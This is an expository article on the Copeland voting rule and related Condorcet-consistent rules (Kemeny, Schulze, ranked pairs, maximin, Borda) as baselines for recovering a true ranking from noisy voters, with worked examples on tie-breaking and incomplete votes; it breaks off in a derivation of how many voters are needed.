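# The Copeland rule and other Condorcet-consistent voting rules as baselines for aggregating rankings from noisy voters

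## Rankings as noisy measurements of a true order

Rank aggregation combines several people's rankings of the same items into one ranking. Sometimes the items have a correct order, and people make mistakes in trying to report it. The Copeland rule is one of the simplest ways to combine such rankings. It compares every pair of items, gives a win to the item that more people ranked higher, and sorts the items by wins minus losses. Researchers often use it as a baseline when they propose a more elaborate method.

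### Four countries and five voters

Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, ran tasks of this kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. In their sample question, participants order the United Kingdom, Vietnam, Russia and Kenya from most to least populated. The correct order, according to the 2019 estimates they used, is Russia, Vietnam, the United Kingdom, Kenya. This is the true ranking, which is unknown to whoever combines the answers. Each participant's answer is a vote, and a voting rule combines these votes into a single ranking of the four countries.

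Here are five made-up votes:

- Russia, Vietnam, United Kingdom, Kenya
- Russia, United Kingdom, Vietnam, Kenya
- United Kingdom, Russia, Vietnam, Kenya
- Russia, United Kingdom, Kenya, Vietnam
- Vietnam, Russia, United Kingdom, Kenya

Four items make six pairs. The pairwise majority for a pair is the item that more than half of the voters rank higher.

| Pair | Votes | Pairwise majority | Correct? |
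|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Vietnam | 4–1 | Russia | yes |
| Russia, United Kingdom | 4–1 | Russia | yes |
| Russia, Kenya | 5–0 | Russia | yes |
| Vietnam, United Kingdom | 2–3 | United Kingdom | no |
| Vietnam, Kenya | 4–1 | Vietnam | yes |
| United Kingdom, Kenya | 5–0 | United Kingdom | yes |

The majority graph records which item beats which, but not the vote counts. Copeland uses only this graph, so the United Kingdom's 3–2 win over Vietnam counts as much as Russia's 5–0 win over Kenya. In this example the majorities form a single order (Russia, United Kingdom, Vietnam, Kenya), and Copeland returns it.

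We can score the result by its Kendall tau distance from the true ranking, which is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. The fourth vote wrongly puts Vietnam below both the United Kingdom and Kenya but orders the other four pairs correctly, so its distance is 2. The Kendall tau correlation converts this distance to a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed order). For *m* items at distance *d* it equals 1 − 4*d*/(*m*(*m* − 1)), which is 1 − *d*/3 for four items, so the fourth vote has a correlation of 1/3. Copeland's ranking has distance 1 and correlation 2/3. The five voters average 1.2 wrong pairs, so the combined ranking is a little better than the average voter and worse than the first one, who made no mistakes.

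With four items, a random ranking gets each of the six pairs wrong half the time, so its expected distance is 3 and its expected correlation is 0. A useful method has to do better. Anyone computing correlations from a published formula should check the formula first. *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026), which presents a public dataset of such votes, prints the formula with a 2 where it needs a 4. As printed, the formula can never exceed 0, but the paper reports correlations as high as 0.92, so the 2 is a misprint and not a sign of a different measure.

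### Condorcet winners and cycles

Russia beats each of the other three countries by pairwise majority, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it puts the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) defines a stricter property, pairwise-majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority whenever such a ranking exists. The Copeland rule has both properties. When such a ranking exists, its top item wins every comparison, the second loses only to the top item, and so on, so sorting by wins reproduces the ranking.

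Pairwise majorities do not always produce a consistent order. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, retells a sixty-voter example from the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician for whom the Condorcet winner is named. In Young's version, the voters judge which of three policies would cut crime most per dollar: more police (*a*), longer sentences (*b*) or training for former convicts (*c*). 33 voters rank *a* above *b*, 42 rank *b* above *c*, and 35 rank *c* above *a*. The majorities form a cycle, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. Each policy wins one comparison and loses one, so there is no Condorcet winner and the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie.

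### The jury theorem

Condorcet published an explanation in 1785 of why a majority choosing between two options should find the truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. Suppose that each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability *p*, and that *p* is above one half. Then the probability of a correct majority rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. With *p* = 0.6, one voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three 64.8 percent and a majority of five 68.3 percent.

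The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct answer with probability *p*. As the number of votes grows, the share of correct ones settles near *p*, so the majority ends up correct if *p* is above one half. If *p* is 0.4, the majority of a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong.

Voters' errors may not be independent even if the voters never talk to each other, because they may have read the same newspapers. If most participants hear far more about the United Kingdom than about Vietnam, many of them will overestimate the United Kingdom, and adding voters with the same reading habits will not cancel the error. Because of common causes like these, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects the conclusion that enormous crowds are infallible, but keeps the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

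The theorem can be applied to rankings by treating each pair of alternatives separately. Pairwise accuracy is the probability that a voter orders a given pair correctly. If it is above one half for every pair and voters err independently of one another, then with enough voters every pairwise majority is correct. The majority graph then matches the true ranking, and any pairwise-majority consistent rule returns that ranking. This holds even if a voter's mistakes on different pairs depend on each other.

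### The Mallows model

Working out how quickly a crowd finds the true order requires a model of how voters err. The usual choice is the Mallows model, which Condorcet essentially proposed but which is named after a statistician who wrote about it in 1957. Caragiannis and colleagues describe drawing a vote from it by tossing a biased coin for each pair of alternatives. The coin gives the correct order with probability *p*, between one half and 1. If the results fit together into a ranking, that ranking is the vote. If they contain a cycle, all the results are discarded and the process starts again.

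A vote with *d* wrong pairs needs *d* incorrect tosses and correct tosses on all the rest. Each wrong pair thus swaps a factor *p* for a factor 1 − *p*, and the probability of the vote is

Pr(vote) = φ^*d* / *Z*, with φ = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and φ is the dispersion. At φ = 0 every vote matches the true order, and as φ approaches 1 the votes approach uniformly random rankings.

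With *p* = 0.6, φ is 2/3. For the four countries, a voter then reports the true ranking about 11.8 percent of the time, each ranking with one wrong pair 7.9 percent of the time, and the complete reversal 1.0 percent of the time. If voters ranked at random, each ranking would appear 4.2 percent of the time. The average vote has 2.15 wrong pairs, compared with 3 for random rankings. These voters are not very accurate, but a large enough group of them will still recover the true order. In the SP-Rank paper, Hosseini and colleagues describe Condorcet's condition as a better-than-even chance of identifying the true ranking, which is much stronger than necessary.

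Because cycles are thrown away, pairwise accuracy equals *p* only for items that are neighbours in the true ranking. At *p* = 0.6 it rises to 66 percent for items two places apart, and to 72 percent for Russia and Kenya, which are three apart. It seems reasonable that distant items are easier to tell apart, but the model also makes all neighbours equally hard to separate, whatever the actual gap between them. *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* (2016) prints an April 2016 list of 48 countries in which Russia has 146.5 million people, Great Britain 65.1 million and Kenya 47.3 million, and φ does not reflect such differences.

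A more serious limitation is that the model's assumptions favour majorities. All voters have the same φ, do better than chance, and err independently, so they share an error only by chance. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the other standard noise models for rankings also assume voters lean towards the correct answer, if only slightly. A guarantee proved under such a model does not cover a crowd in which most people are misinformed.

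### Truth and taste

Most writing about voting rules concerns elections, where a ranking expresses a voter's preferences rather than an estimate of a true order. In the experiment with the four countries, participants also ranked paintings by auction price, for which there is a correct order. A voter who disagrees with the majority about price is probably mistaken. There may be no correct order for the same paintings by beauty, so a voter who disagrees with the majority about that just has different taste.

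Young calls the truth-seeking view "rationalist" and the taste-based view "relativist". Under the relativist view, the aim is a fair compromise, and theorists judge a rule by general principles, such as that duplicating every ballot should not change the outcome. Caragiannis and colleagues note that natural combinations of such principles are impossible to satisfy together, so this approach cannot settle which rule is best. Under the rationalist view, the better rule for a given noise model is the one more likely to return the true ranking. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, calls the rationalist view "epistemic".

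It is not always obvious whether a vote has a correct answer. In Young's view, members of a central bank who all want growth, and disagree only about which interest rate will bring it, are looking for a correct answer even though they decide by voting. A practical check is whether some fact could show a voter to be wrong. If none could, there is no true order from which to compute a Kendall tau distance, and results about accuracy do not apply.

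### From Llull to Young

Ramon Llull described counting pairwise wins in a tract on choosing church officials that scholars date to between 1274 and 1283. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) edited and translated it in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*. In Llull's procedure, two candidates leave the hall, and the others declare under oath which of them is worthier. The winner gets a dot, or both do if the vote is tied. After every pair has been compared, the candidate with the most dots wins. In Llull's novel *Blaquerna*, of about 1283, a nun already recommends a method of this family to her convent as a way to find the truth about who would make the best abbess.

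Llull's later treatise of 1299 describes a system that eliminates candidates one after another, as Drton, Hägele and colleagues (2001) explain in *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings*. Popular accounts often credit the rule to this treatise by mistake. Drton and colleagues add that the literature on elections overlooked Llull entirely until about 1990 and credited Condorcet instead.

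Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 was partly an attack on a rival, Jean-Charles de Borda, whose rule gives an item one point for every item ranked below it on each ballot. Condorcet gave an example with 81 voters and three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so Peter is the Condorcet winner, yet Borda's rule puts Paul first, by 109 points to 101. Condorcet thought this absurd. The Copeland rule picks Peter. Arthur Copeland proposed it in an unpublished 1951 seminar paper at the University of Michigan.

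*Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) interprets the *Essai* statistically. If votes are error-prone reports of a true order, the natural choice is the ranking under which the observed votes are most probable. Under the Mallows model, each disagreement between a proposed ranking and a vote multiplies the probability by φ, so that ranking is the one with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the votes, which is the ranking the Kemeny rule chooses. In the sixty-voter cycle, the rule picks *b*, *c*, *a*, which agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise judgments. The runner-up, *a*, *b*, *c*, agrees with 100. At *p* = 0.6, the four extra agreements make the observed votes about five times as probable under *b*, *c*, *a* as under *a*, *b*, *c*.

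Young also found that, contrary to Condorcet's claim, the Condorcet winner is not always the item most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. For example, Peter beats Paul by a single vote, but Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12, a wider margin than Peter's over Jack. Suppose that all six orders are equally likely beforehand and the votes follow the Mallows model. The probability that a candidate is best is then the sum of the probabilities of the two orders that rank that candidate first. Paul is more likely than Peter to be best when *p* is below about 0.515, and Peter is more likely above that. The size of the wins therefore matters when voters are barely better than chance, but the majority graph does not record it.

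### What the baseline is for

Copeland uses only the votes and has no settings to adjust. In the method that Hosseini and colleagues tested against it, participants also predict how other people will answer, and the researchers choose two numerical settings by trying out values on a separate set of questions. Running Copeland alongside this method gives an idea of what the votes alone would have yielded. If the more elaborate method does no better, the additional questions were a waste of the participants' time.

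A result better than Copeland's needs more careful interpretation. Copeland ignores margins that Kemeny and Borda use, so a new method could beat it just by making better use of the same ballots. Hosseini and colleagues guard against this to some extent by including other vote-only rules, five in the study with the four countries and two in the SP-Rank paper. But a better rule can't correct the errors in every set of votes. In the five-voter example, Kemeny makes the same mistake about Vietnam as Copeland because three of the five voters made it.

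## Computing a Copeland ranking and settling its ties

The pairwise majorities in the five made-up votes on country populations formed a single order, so Copeland ranked the countries without ties. When the majorities form a cycle, Copeland produces ties, and whoever runs it has to decide how to break them. The following nine votes show how much the result can depend on that decision. The true ranking is A, B, C, D.

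- Four voters rank A, B, C, D.
- Three voters rank B, C, A, D.
- Two voters rank C, A, B, D.

The first four voters make no mistakes and the other five each get two pairs wrong, so the average voter gets about 1.1 of the six pairs wrong.

### The procedure

1. **Tally each pair.** For every pair of items, count how many voters rank the first above the second.
2. **Mark the winner of each pair.** The item with the larger count wins.
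3. **Score the items.** Count each item's wins, or subtract its losses from its wins.
4. **Sort the items** from the highest score to the lowest.
5. **Break any ties** by a method chosen in advance.

The tallies for the nine votes are below. Each cell gives the number of voters who rank the row's item above the column's item.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | – | 7 | 9 |
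| C | 5 | 2 | – | 9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A beats B 6 to 3, B beats C 7 to 2, and C beats A 5 to 4. All three beat D 9 to 0. A, B and C therefore each have two wins and one loss, and D has three losses. Copeland correctly ranks D last and leaves the other three tied.

Almost all of the computing time goes into the first step rather than scoring or sorting. Each vote on *m* items has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs to check, so the work for *n* votes grows as *n* times *m*². Nine votes on four items need 54 checks. A thousand votes on a hundred items need about five million, which a laptop can do in seconds.

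### Scoring a tied pair

A pair can tie if the number of voters is even or if some votes are incomplete, and published versions of Copeland score ties differently. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) group these versions into one family in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*. A win earns one point, a loss earns nothing, and a tie earns each item α points, where α is a number from 0 to 1. They report that "Copeland" most often means α = ½ and less often α = 0. Llull's procedure, which gave both candidates a dot after a tied vote, has α = 1. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) uses the same family, with "Copeland" alone meaning α = ½.

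Wins minus losses gives the same order as α = ½. If an item has *w* wins, *l* losses and *t* ties, these add up to *m* − 1, so

*w* − *l* = 2(*w* + *t*/2) − (*m* − 1).

The right-hand side is the α = ½ score, doubled and shifted by a constant. Some researchers instead rescale the score to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the order either. In *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022), if there are no ties, a score of 0.6 means that a policy proposal beats 60 percent of the others.

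Changing α can change the order. If one of the five voters who rank C above A drops out, A and C tie at 4 to 4, and the other majorities keep their direction.

| Item | Wins | Tied pairs | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = ½, the Copeland ranking matches the true ranking. Counting only wins leaves A tied with B, and Llull's version leaves B tied with C. A paper that reports "Copeland" results for an even number of votes should therefore state the α it used.

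More confusingly, some papers use the name for a different count. The "Copeland counting algorithm" in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) ranks items by how many single comparisons they win, without first deciding each pair by majority. Chebotarev and Shamis's *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization* applies a "Copeland index" to a set of comparisons, calculated as the number of single wins minus the number of single losses. On the nine complete votes, A and B each win 19 single comparisons, C wins 16 and D wins 0, which are their Borda scores. A baseline labelled "Copeland" may therefore be Borda, so the formula or the code is worth checking.

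### Breaking the ties

If no pairwise contest is tied, any cycle in the majorities produces at least one tie in the Copeland scores. Each of the *m* items has between 0 and *m* − 1 wins, so the scores can all differ only if one item beats every other, the next loses only to that item, and so on to the bottom. The majorities then form a single order, which has no cycles.

With an odd number of complete votes, Copeland can differ from another pairwise-majority consistent rule only when the pairwise majorities form a cycle. Copeland's ranking then depends partly on how ties are broken.

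The most neutral way to break the tie is to order A, B and C at random. Each of their three pairs then comes out wrong half the time, so they contribute 1.5 wrong pairs on average. This is worse than the average voter, who gets 1.1 pairs wrong, even though four of the nine voters knew the whole ranking.

Breaking ties by Borda score puts C third, because C has 16 points and A and B each have 19. A and B remain tied, and choosing between them at random reduces the expected error to 0.5. Rerunning Copeland on only the three tied items doesn't break the tie, because each beats exactly one of the others.

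Ties should not be broken by accident, which can happen because many sorting functions leave tied items in the order they received them. If the data file lists the items by their true rank, as files with an answer key often do, the program will return A, B, C, D and appear to make no mistakes. If the file lists them from worst to best, the same program and the same votes will give C, B, A, D, which puts three pairs in the wrong order. Shuffling the items before sorting keeps the file's order from deciding the ties.

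Papers don't always use the same tie-break throughout. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) illustrates Copeland "with Borda tie-breaking" on votes that contain no ties, so the tie-break has no effect. For its new methods, the paper specifies random tie-breaking.

### The same votes under other rules

The usual alternatives to Copeland can all start from the same table of tallies.

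**Kemeny** minimises the total Kendall tau distance to the votes, which is the number of disagreements in the table below. D must be last, because moving it above any other item adds nine disagreements. That leaves six rankings to check.

| Ranking | Pair A, B | Pair B, C | Pair A, C | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| B, C, A, D | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| B, A, C, D | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
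| C, A, B, D | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| A, C, B, D | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| C, B, A, D | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

Kemeny returns the true ranking. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, gives an equivalent way to do the calculation. Any ranking must disagree with at least the minority on each pair, which here makes 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 disagreements unavoidable. Each majority that a ranking reverses then adds its margin to the total. A, B, C, D reverses only C's win over A, which has a margin of 1, so its total is 10. B, C, A, D reverses A's win over B, which adds 3, and C, A, B, D reverses B's win over C, which adds 5.

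**Slater** returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise majorities, whatever their margins. Each of the three rankings just mentioned contradicts one, so all three tie. Picking one of them at random gives 0, 2 or 2 wrong pairs, about 1.3 on average.

**Ranked pairs** accepts the majorities one at a time, from largest to smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. It first accepts the three 9–0 wins over D, then B over C (7–2) and A over B (6–3). It skips the last majority, C over A (5–4), because A is already above B and B above C. The resulting ranking is A, B, C, D.

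The **Schulze** method also counts indirect wins. A beats B and B beats C, so a path of wins leads from A to C. The strength of a path is the smallest winning tally along it, which is 6 here. The path from C to A is the direct win, with strength 5, so A ranks above C even though C wins their direct comparison. The strongest path from A to B has strength 6, against 5 in the other direction (B to C to A). The strongest path from B to C has strength 7, against 5 in the other direction (C to A to B). No path starts at D, so D ranks last. The ranking is again A, B, C, D.

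When programming Schulze, how you score the items can determine whether they tie. The description by Hosseini and colleagues allows for a score that adds up the positive differences between path strengths. On the nine votes, this would tie A (1 + 1 + 9 = 11) with B (2 + 9 = 11). Their worked example instead counts how many other items each item beats on path strength, which gives A three wins, B two, C one and D none.

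**Maximin** scores an item by its worst tally against any other item. A's worst is 4 (against C), B's is 3 (against A), C's is 2 (against B) and D's is 0. Sorting by these numbers gives A, B, C, D.

The table of tallies also gives the Borda scores. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, write an item's score as the sum of its tallies, which is its row total. A has 6 + 4 + 9 = 19 points, B has 3 + 7 + 9 = 19, C has 16 and D has 0. Borda ties A and B, and breaking the tie at random adds 0.5 wrongly ordered pairs on average.

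| Rule | Result on the nine votes | Expected wrong pairs | Work after the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, B and C tied, then D | 1.5 | about *m*² |
| Slater | three rankings tied | 1.3 | NP-hard |
| Kemeny | A, B, C, D | 0 | NP-hard |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C, D | 0 | about *m*⁴ if programmed simply |
| Schulze | A, B, C, D | 0 | about *m*³ |
| Maximin | A, B, C, D | 0 | about *m*² |
| Borda | A and B tied, then C, D | 0.5 | about *m*² |

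### What the margins add

Copeland and Slater do worst because they use only the majority graph, in which the three items in the cycle are indistinguishable. The other five rules use the tallies, and four of them discard or outweigh the narrowest majority. *Weighted tournament solutions*, by Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, divides rules based on pairwise comparisons mainly by whether they depend only on the direction of each majority or also on its strength.

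Adding voters in the same proportions wouldn't break the Copeland tie. With 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 voters in the three groups, C would beat A by 1,000 votes, but the three items would still be tied.

But this example favours the other rules because the narrowest majority happens to be the wrong one. If the true ranking were B, C, A, D, then Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and maximin would still return A, B, C, D from the same votes, now with two wrong pairs. Copeland with random tie-breaking would still average 1.5 wrong pairs.

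Narrow majorities should be wrong more often than wide ones if voters err independently. Suppose each voter is right 60 percent of the time and both orders of a pair are equally likely beforehand. Taking that pair on its own, each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A majority with a margin of 1 has a 60 percent chance of being right, a margin of 3 has 77 percent, and a margin of 5 has 88 percent. These figures don't hold if voters share an error, because the wrong order can then win by a wide margin.

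Discarding margins also makes it harder to say how certain a ranking is. Zhang (2026), in *Ranking with Confidence*, computed confidence intervals for the ranks of 24 American football quarterbacks from the rankings of 13 experts. One method adds up the estimated probabilities that a player outranks each of the others, which is equivalent to Borda when the votes are complete. The other counts how many of these probabilities exceed one half, as Copeland does. The second method gave wider intervals and fitted the experts' rankings less well, which Zhang attributes to the cut-off at one half. This is evidence that the cut-off loses detail, but the study could not test which method is more accurate because there was no true ranking to compare with.

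### Choosing a rule

Copeland's main advantage is that anyone with the tallies can check the scores by hand, with no parameters to tune. Borda is equally simple and takes even less computation, because a program can add up the points directly from the votes without comparing pairs, but it is not Condorcet-consistent.

Copeland also limits the errors that cycles can cause. Suppose every item in some group beats every item outside it, as A, B and C all beat D. If the group has *s* items, each member has at least *m* − *s* wins. An outsider can beat only other outsiders, so it has at most *m* − *s* − 1 wins. The group therefore ranks above the rest, and a cycle inside it can't affect the order of the items below.

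Within a cycle, Copeland can not only leave ties but also put two items in the opposite order from Kemeny. Suppose A beats B and C by one vote each and loses to D by five, while B beats C and D, and C beats D, by three votes each. These margins are possible because, by a theorem that Peters cites, some set of votes produces any margins that are all odd or all even. Copeland gives A and B two wins each, and C and D one each, so A shares first place. Kemeny puts A last, because the order B, C, D, A contradicts only A's two wins, whose margins total two votes, while A, B, C, D contradicts D's five-vote win over A. A's place depends on whether two very narrow wins should count for more than one heavy loss.

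Maximin is a reasonable way to choose a winner but a strange way to produce a complete ranking. The example in Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan's paper shows this well. With the items renamed, the votes are as follows:

- 44 voters rank P, Q, R, S.
- 24 voters rank Q, R, S, P.
- 18 voters rank R, S, Q, P.
- 14 voters rank S, R, Q, P.

The pairwise majorities form no cycle. Q beats R and S by 68 to 32, R beats S by 86 to 14, and P loses to each of the others by 56 to 44. Copeland, Kemeny, Slater, ranked pairs and Schulze all return Q, R, S, P. Maximin returns Q, P, R, S, with P second because its defeats are narrow, even though it loses every comparison. Borda returns Q, R, P, S. Maximin and Borda are not pairwise-majority consistent, so a study can find a difference between Copeland and either of them even if its votes produce no majority cycles.

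Kemeny and Slater take too long to compute for some large problems. Both are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Kemeny is easy with two voters, because either voter's ranking is optimal. Earlier proofs had established hardness for every even number of voters from four upwards and every odd number from seven. Peters settled the remaining cases by proving that the problem is hard with three voters. Adding one vote and its exact reverse changes no margin, so the result extends to five voters and every larger odd number. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the construction in July 2026, and Peters then worked with AI models to simplify it.

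In Peters's construction, every majority has a margin of 1. Kemeny therefore gives the same penalty for overruling any majority, so it chooses the same rankings as Slater, and the proof applies to Slater as well.

The Kemeny ranking gets harder to compute as the number of items grows, but this hardly matters for small sets. Four items have 24 possible rankings. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but a program can avoid listing them by finding the best order for every subset of the items, from the smallest subsets to the largest, and there are only about a million subsets. If every item in one group beats every item outside it, the program can also rank the group and the rest separately. Computation is therefore no reason to leave Kemeny out of a study with four or five items per question.

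Schulze and ranked pairs use the margins and remain fast for larger sets. Schulze takes about a million steps for a hundred items. Ranked pairs needs a fixed order for majorities of equal size, since different orders can produce different rankings. Fixing one order in advance avoids the much harder problem of finding every item that could win under at least one order, which Seedig and colleagues showed stays hard even for a small constant number of voters.

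If only the top item matters, a rule by Nicolaus Tideman, who also invented ranked pairs, can replace Kemeny and takes less computation. It adds up the margins of each item's defeats and picks the item with the smallest total. In the nine-voter example, the totals are 1 for A, 3 for B, 5 for C and 27 for D, so the rule picks A. Elkind and Shah proved that the best ranking with this rule's winner on top never has more than twice as many disagreements as Kemeny's ranking.

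A sensible minimum baseline is Copeland with random tie-breaking, plus one rule that uses the pairwise margins. Kemeny suits small sets of alternatives, and Schulze or ranked pairs suits large ones. If the two rules score about the same, cycles and ties probably had little effect.

### Incomplete votes

So far every voter has ranked every item. Voters can't reasonably be expected to do this when there are many items, so some rankings are incomplete. How to handle a missing item depends on why it is missing.

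Suppose first that the organiser asks each voter for only their top *k* items. Any item a voter leaves out then belongs below the ones they list. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, therefore count a listed item as beating an unlisted one and leave two unlisted items uncompared. In the nine-voter example, the top two items of each vote are enough to reproduce all the tallies among A, B and C, so Copeland gives the same three-way tie.

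Copeland can miss the Condorcet winner when it uses only the first choice from each vote. In one of their examples, 20 voters rank *a* > *d* > *c* > *b*, 10 rank *b* > *c* > *d* > *a*, 15 rank *c* > *d* > *b* > *a*, and 17 rank *d* > *c* > *a* > *b*. From first choices alone, Copeland picks *a*, which has 20 votes to *d*'s 17, even though 42 of the 62 voters prefer *d* to *a*. With the top two items from each vote, Copeland picks *d*, the Condorcet winner.

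Ayadi and colleagues also measured how often short votes lead to the same winner as complete ones. For each setting, they drew 1,000 sets of votes on seven items from the Mallows model. The table shows the results for votes that list two items.

| Dispersion φ | Votes | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 62.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 83.8% | 87.3% |

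Copeland's results degrade more than Borda's when the votes are noisy and few. The difference may come partly from ties, since noisy votes produce more cycles. These percentages measure agreement with the winner under complete votes, not with the true best item, and they don't cover the rest of the ranking.

When a voter leaves out an item because they don't know it, however, Zhang objects to placing it last, because this treats a lack of knowledge as a low opinion. Suppose that in the nine-vote example, two of the four voters who would rank A first have never heard of A and rank only B, C, D. If the organiser puts A at the bottom of their votes, B beats A by 5 to 4, and Copeland returns B, C, A, D, with two wrong pairs. If the organiser leaves those two voters out of every comparison with A, A still beats B, by 4 to 3, and the three-way tie remains.

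When some voters have not compared a pair, the majority should be measured among only those who have. Of the nine voters, seven compared A and B, and four of them preferred A. A program that requires more than half of all nine voters would not count A as beating B, because 4 is less than 4.5. Zhang corrects this by using each item's share of the votes on that pair, which is four sevenths for A.

The correction doesn't replace the missing information. Leaving out the two voters reduces A's margin over B from 3 to 1 and raises C's margin over A from 1 to 3. Kemeny now reverses A's win over B, because it has the smallest margin of the three majorities, and returns B, C, A, D. In this case the missing votes hurt Kemeny, which uses margins, more than they hurt Copeland.

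A single short vote can also make an item's position depend on α, the value of a tied pair. In an example from *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014), three voters submit the rankings *a* > *b* > *c* > *p*, *b* > *c* > *a* > *p*, and *p* > *c* > *a* > *b*, and a fourth lists only *p*. Item *p* ties with each of the other items at 2 to 2, and the others form a cycle. Scoring by wins minus losses gives every item 0. If only wins count, *p* is last with none, while the other three have one each. Under Llull's scoring, *p* is first with 3 points, and the others have 2 each.

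The worst gap is a pair that nobody compares. This happens when the organiser splits a long list into smaller questions. In the crowd data of Hosseini and colleagues, for example, each question covered five of 36 items, and most pairs never appeared together. Suppose the nine voters rank A, B and C in one question and B, C and D in another. All the tallies stay the same, except that nobody compares A with D.

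The missing pair is now one that A would probably have won. A has one win and one loss, while B and C still have two wins and one loss each. Copeland ties B and C for first and puts A third, with an expected 2.5 wrong pairs. Treating the missing pair as a tie gives A 1.5 points, which is still less than 2. Dividing each item's wins by the number of opponents it was compared with gives A one half and B and C two thirds each, so A remains third. Zhang's share of the votes is undefined for the missing pair because it divides zero by zero.

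The reason is that A's missing opponent was the weakest item. Chebotarev and Shamis note more generally that, when comparisons are incomplete, totals of wins and losses don't account for how many comparisons an item had or how strong its opponents were. In their smallest example, one voter ranks *X*₂ and *X*₃ above *X*₄, and another ranks *X*₁ above *X*₃. *X*₁ and *X*₂ have one win each, so Copeland ties them, but Chebotarev and Shamis would put *X*₁ slightly ahead because it beat the stronger opponent.

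Rules that can infer a missing result from other results handle the split questions better. Under Kemeny, the ranking A, B, C, D still overrules only C's one-vote win over A, and any ranking with D above A would contradict more votes. Ranked pairs accepts A over B and B over D, which puts A above D. Schulze finds a path from A through B to D and none in the other direction. All three return the true ranking. Maximin does too if the program skips the missing pair, but if the program enters a tally of zero for that pair, A ties with D for last place.

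Computing exactly how far the missing comparisons could change a Copeland ranking takes too long in general. Deciding whether an item's best or worst possible rank passes a given position is NP-complete, according to *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020). *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information* (2016) proves that deciding whether an item could still win is also NP-complete for every α strictly between 0 and 1, even when each vote lacks at most one pair.

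A rough range is easy to find, however. If an item leads a pair by more votes than are missing for that pair, its win is safe. The fewest wins an item can have is its number of safe wins, and the most is that number plus its pairs that are still open. With the split questions, A has one or two wins, B and C have two, and D has zero or one. A could still share first place, but D can't reach B or C. The range may be too wide, because the missing votes would have to fit into consistent rankings, but it shows which parts of a Copeland ranking are already settled and which might depend on the missing votes.

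## How many voters are needed when most are informed

When an odd number of voters each rank every item, Copeland returns the true ranking without a tie-break exactly when all the pairwise majorities are correct. It therefore needs enough voters to make a wrong majority unlikely. How many that takes depends on the voters' pairwise accuracy, which is well above one half for an informed voter. If most voters are informed and they err independently, a few hundred votes can be enough even for a long list.

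### From one pair to the whole ranking

Take a single pair, and suppose that each of *n* voters orders it correctly with probability *p*, which is above one half. The majority fails if at least half of the votes on the pair are wrong, counting a tie as a failure. A particular sequence of right and wrong votes with *c* correct ones has probability *p*^*c* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *c*). If *c* is at most *n*/2, this can't exceed (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2), because *p* is the larger of the two factors and appears at most half the time. There are at most 2^*n* such sequences, so

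Pr(wrong majority) ≤ (4*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2) = (1 − 4(*p* − ½)²)^(*n*/2) ≤ exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²).

The last step uses the inequality 1 − *x* ≤ e^(−*x*). The result is a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its expected value.

A list of *m* items has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one majority is wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs, even if a voter's mistakes on different pairs are related. To keep that sum below a chosen risk ε, it is enough to have

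*n* ≥ ln(*m*(*m* − 1)/(2ε)) / (2(*p* − ½)²).

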